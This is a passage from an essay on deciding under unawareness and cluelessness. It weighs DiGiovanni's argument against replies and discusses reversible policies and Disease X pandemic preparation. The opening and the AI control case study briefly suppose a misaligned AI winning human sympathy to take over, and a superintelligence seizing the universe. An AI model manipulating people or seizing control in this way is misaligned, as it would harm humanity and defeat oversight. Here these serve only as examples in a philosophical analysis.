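Next, he argues that intuition can't put a precise enough value on what is missing. Suppose she campaigns for the welfare of digital minds, then realises that this might help a misaligned AI win people's sympathy and take over. Whether she should now expect undiscovered considerations to be bad too, and how bad, depends on how people come across ideas. Someone eager to act may mostly think of reasons to act, while a cautious person thinks of reasons not to. What people happen to read and whom they talk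 to also influence them. She therefore can't assume that the possibilities she knows about are a fair sample of the rest.

To represent this, he replaces ordinary expected value with "unawareness-inclusive expected value". The altruist lists the possibilities she knows about and adds a catch-all for everything else. She then divides each vague possibility into more specific versions and gives each version a value. Since she has no good reason to choose one set of probabilities for them, she keeps a whole set of reasonable probability distributions, P. A strategy then has a range of expected values instead of one, and strategy A is better than strategy B only if

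E_p[V | A] > E_p[V | B] for every distribution p in P,

where V is the value of the future.

For example, a misaligned superintelligence might fill the universe with paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of it. Let the first outcome be worth 0 and the second 10. If the paperclip outcome has an 80% chance, a takeover is worth 2 in expectation, but if it has a 20% chance, a takeover is worth 8. A future worth 5 would be better than the takeover under the first distribution and worse under the second. If both distributions are reasonable, the two futures are incomparable. This is different from being equally good, because a tiny improvement to one of them might not make it the better choice, as it would if they were equal.

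DiGiovanni concludes that concern for the impartial good gives no reason to choose one strategy over another. His later summary, *Cluelessness* (2026), makes explicit the premise that people are justified in preferring strategy A to strategy B on impartial grounds only if they have reason to expect that an ideal version of themselves, who could add up all the consequences, would rate A higher.

### A test case from AI safety

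His case study is work on AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm even if they are misaligned. He divides the long-term future into four outcomes: rogue AI locks in its values, benevolent humans lock in theirs, malevolent humans lock in theirs, or something else happens. The effect of the work is the sum of the changes in each outcome's probability, each multiplied by that outcome's value.

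In one version, control work makes the rogue outcome 2 percentage points less likely. The benevolent outcome gains 1 point, the malevolent one 0.1 and the catch-all 0.9. If their values are 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0 respectively, the total is

(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058.

He then changes his assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumption that changes | Effect before | Effect after |
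| --- | --- | --- |
| The benevolent outcome is worth 0.2 instead of 2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| Control work makes the rogue outcome 0.5 points more likely instead of 0.5 points less likely, and the catch-all loses the difference | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| Most of the probability taken from the rogue outcome goes to a bad catch-all instead of the benevolent outcome | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

The first row shows that people can be wrong about how good an outcome would be. The others show that they can be wrong about what their work will do, for instance because better control makes companies complacent. DiGiovanni admits he made up the numbers, and his point is that nobody has good grounds for narrower ranges.

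The result in the first row is negative whenever the benevolent outcome is worth less than about 1.4, or twice the rogue one. It therefore doesn't require the seemingly perverse value of 0.2, which is less than a third of the rogue outcome's value. The threshold is so high because nearly half the probability goes to a catch-all worth nothing. If all of it went to the benevolent outcome, control work would be good whenever that outcome was better than the rogue one. His conclusion therefore depends on treating some quite pessimistic assumptions about side effects as reasonable.

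### Do unknown effects cancel out?

Perhaps the effects nobody has thought of are as likely to be good as bad. Hilary Greaves accepts this reasoning for simple cases in a 2016 paper on cluelessness. Helping a stranger across a road may slightly delay traffic and change which children people conceive, one of whom might become a tyrant. But not helping could also lead to a tyrant, and nothing suggests that either outcome is more likely. She distinguishes this from complex cluelessness, in which there are reasons to expect both good and bad unforeseen effects but no clear way to weigh them. Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* combines this problem with a rule like DiGiovanni's and concludes that no compelling decision theory yet supports focusing on the long term without downplaying how little people know.

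The appeal to symmetry answers DiGiovanni's argument only if the undiscovered side effects balance exactly. That balance is unlikely to last, because discovering a new side effect gives people evidence about the others. A commenter on *Cluelessness* replied that people should use this evidence to improve their estimates. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence points in several directions and that nobody knows what the overall adjustment should be.

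Greaves and MacAskill reply more directly that unawareness is not fundamentally different from ordinary uncertainty, and that no reasonable set of probabilities would undermine the case for reducing AI risk. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how badly such efforts could backfire. The two sides disagree about how wide the range of reasonable estimates should be, and neither can settle the question with a track record, because nobody has measured the effects of any action on the whole future.

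### Giving the unforeseen a probability

Steele and Stefánsson give some reasons to think that people can plan for surprises they cannot describe. For example, people compare going to a film festival with staying at home, even though part of the festival's appeal is discovering films they have never heard of. Likewise, a government deciding whether to reflect sunlight away from the Earth could reserve some probability for side effects that nobody has imagined. It might expect them to be bad because major new technologies have often damaged natural and social systems in unexpected ways.

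Suppose the government assigns an 80% probability to the effects it knows about, with an expected gain of 10, and the other 20% to the catch-all for side effects it hasn't named. The plan is worth trying only if the expected loss under the catch-all is less than 40, since 0.8 × 10 = 0.2 × 40. The government has to judge how bad these side effects would be, but it doesn't have to name them.

Reserving probability also makes the three-policy example less alarming. If the three listed futures are equally likely, policy 3 still has the highest expected score unless the unlisted future is more than about 21% likely. But this calculation uses the scores of 70, 40 and 0, which real planners would not have. Reserving 20% for "something else" won't affect their choice unless they have some idea which policy would do best in it.

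Steele and Stefánsson also argue that people should usually defer to their better-informed future selves. Someone planning a beach trip might give sunshine a 40% chance, cloud 40% and some other weather 20%. If she expects to raise that last figure once she realises what the other weather could be, she should raise it now. This rule keeps her beliefs consistent but doesn't tell her what she will learn. They also think there is no general rule for how beliefs should change when a new possibility comes to light. Their method therefore shows that planning for the unforeseen is coherent, and it works best where there is a record of past surprises. It doesn't refute DiGiovanni's objection that any precise number for the whole future would be arbitrary.

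### Other ways to choose

In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it attracted 76 essays and did not significantly change the three judges' minds. DiGiovanni was one of the judges, so the verdict is not quite independent.

Elliott Thornley's winning essay shows that some preferences can be justified even under DiGiovanni's rule. Suppose there are two reasonable probability distributions. Project A is worth 100 under the first and nothing under the second, project B is the reverse, and project C is worth 40 under both. Neither A nor B is better than C under both distributions. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B is worth 50 under both, so an altruist has a reason not to choose C. This challenges the claim that no preference is ever justified. Jesse Clifton, another judge, found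 the argument neat but doubted how much guidance it offers, because a project that is best under one distribution may be terrible under another. He also questioned whether people must prefer the coin toss, since it leaves them with a project that isn't better than C under both distributions.

Magnus Vinding, in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects to requiring unanimity, because the choice then counts as indeterminate even if 999 distributions favour A and only one favours B. He suggests measuring how strongly the ranges of expected value favour A, for example by dividing the difference between their midpoints by the sum of their half-widths. If A's expected value lies between −1 and 9 and B's between −3 and 3, the result is (4 − 0) ÷ (5 + 3), or 0.5. This lets preferences come in degrees, but it needs ranges with clear ends. Clifton thinks the ends are hopelessly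 vague, and in the AI control example they are guesses.

A third prizewinner defends "bracketing", or ignoring effects whose overall direction nobody can judge. In this version, people ask whether a choice is better or worse for each person it affects, and count only the people for whom they can answer. For example, a child who would otherwise die of malaria is clearly better off with a bed net. On this view, impartial altruists don't have to weigh all the consequences together. According to Aldred and Tremlett, DiGiovanni became more sympathetic to this version. But he thinks donating bed nets would also help some people in the distant future and harm others, which leaves the overall verdict unclear.

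### Carrying on regardless

Some replies may be true but don't answer the argument, because they give no impartial reason for choosing A over B. A commenter on *Cluelessness* says that if no action is better than any other, people might as well do what they were already planning. Others say that everyone has to choose something.

Carrying on can also do harm. DiGiovanni says that honesty and compassion still matter if the impartial good offers no guidance. Suppose a campaigner thinks a lie would help pass an AI treaty and so benefit trillions of future people. If she can't tell whether the treaty would make the whole future better, she loses her reason for lying but still has a reason to be honest.

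*A case for ignoring unawareness*, by Toby Crisford, recommends relying on simple, robust arguments. This could solve the problem if people can identify better outcomes more often with such arguments than with complicated ones. Without evidence that they can, the recommendation only provides a way to make a decision.

Most governments also have narrower aims than an impartial altruist. DiGiovanni accepts that people can compare actions well enough when they pursue familiar, local goals. Jim Buhler, in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that it is unclear where understanding becomes too vague to trust. Protecting one country from pandemics for thirty years is harder than treating a headache but far easier than improving the entire future. The argument about impartial altruism therefore shouldn't stop a health ministry from making plans, even though this difference doesn't answer it. It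 threatens claims about the value of civilisation over billions of years much more, including those for and against Maxipok.

### Steps that can be undone

Planners who can't foresee every problem can still choose policies that they can change when one appears. Suppose a permanent policy scores 60 if nothing unexpected happens and −100 if something does. A reversible policy scores 50 in the first case and −10 in the second, because the government can abandon it. The reversible policy has the higher expected score if the chance of a surprise is above 10%, so planners can choose between the two by estimating that chance, without knowing what the surprise will be.

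Steele and Stefánsson describe how Australia released a moth in the 1920s to control the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. People could have stopped digging up the cactus by hand at any time, but nobody could have recalled the moths if they had started eating native plants. The moths successfully controlled the cactus, but some other species that Australia introduced to control pests caused serious problems.

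Small trials can reveal surprises while the harm is still tolerable. A smaller test using the same fuel as Castle Bravo might have exposed the mistake about lithium-7. But some effects appear only at full scale or after many years, when it may be too late to go back. Going back also requires an alternative. For example, a government that wants to stop using AI to run its tax system will need people who still know how to run the system themselves.

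Delay can close off options permanently, for example if AI companies become too powerful to regulate while a government waits. DiGiovanni similarly objects that saving money for later might encourage others to postpone urgent work. He thinks such side effects make the overall value of waiting unclear for an impartial altruist. But a government with a definite goal can weigh them against the benefits of flexibility.

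### Disease X

In 2018, the World Health Organization added "Disease X" to its list of priority diseases. The name stood for a serious international epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to make people ill. COVID-19 fitted that description less than two years later. Planning for Disease X means developing tests, treatments and vaccines that researchers can quickly adapt to a new pathogen, whereas Britain's influenza plan had assumed a particular disease.

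Detection can work in a similar way. An ordinary PCR test looks for a genetic sequence that its designers already know. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage. Analysts can then look for any fragment whose share keeps rising, even if they don't recognise it. If a virus's share of the material doubles every week, it will rise from one part in a billion to about one in a million in ten weeks. A system that can pick up one part in ten million would detect the virus roughly three weeks before one that needs one part in a million.

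Both kinds of preparation rely on assumptions. Sequencing sewage works only if the pathogen has genetic material and enough of it reaches the sewers. It would miss prions, which are infectious proteins, and Nielsen mentions prion design as a possible misuse of biological AI. It might also detect a virus with a long incubation period only after millions of people had caught it. Adaptable vaccines require a target that the immune system can attack, and vaccine developers struggled with HIV for decades.

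Nielsen discusses other defences that don't require anyone to identify the threat in advance. One speculative idea is a wearable device that detects dangers in the environment and adjusts the wearer's immune system in response. Another is to make ordinary buildings much safer. He notes that laboratories designed for dangerous airborne pathogens cost very roughly $1,000 per square foot, about as much as property in San Francisco, so rich societies could probably afford better protection if biological disasters became common. Cleaner air would help against many airborne diseases, but not against one spread through food.

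A defence that covers more threats usually does less about each of them. An influenza vaccine protects only against influenza, but it can be ready before an outbreak. Stored food helps in almost any emergency, but it doesn't cure disease. Planners who give up on predicting the exact threat must still guess which kinds of threat to spend money on. Even planning for Disease X assumes that the next disaster will be an infectious disease.

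Monitoring also gives power to whoever controls it, so Nielsen wants technical safeguards, such as encryption that would let a company screen an order for synthetic DNA without reading it. An alarm is useful only if someone acts on it. If one unfamiliar sequence in fifty turns out to be dangerous, officials will have to keep investigating after dozens of false alarms, without knowing what they are looking for.
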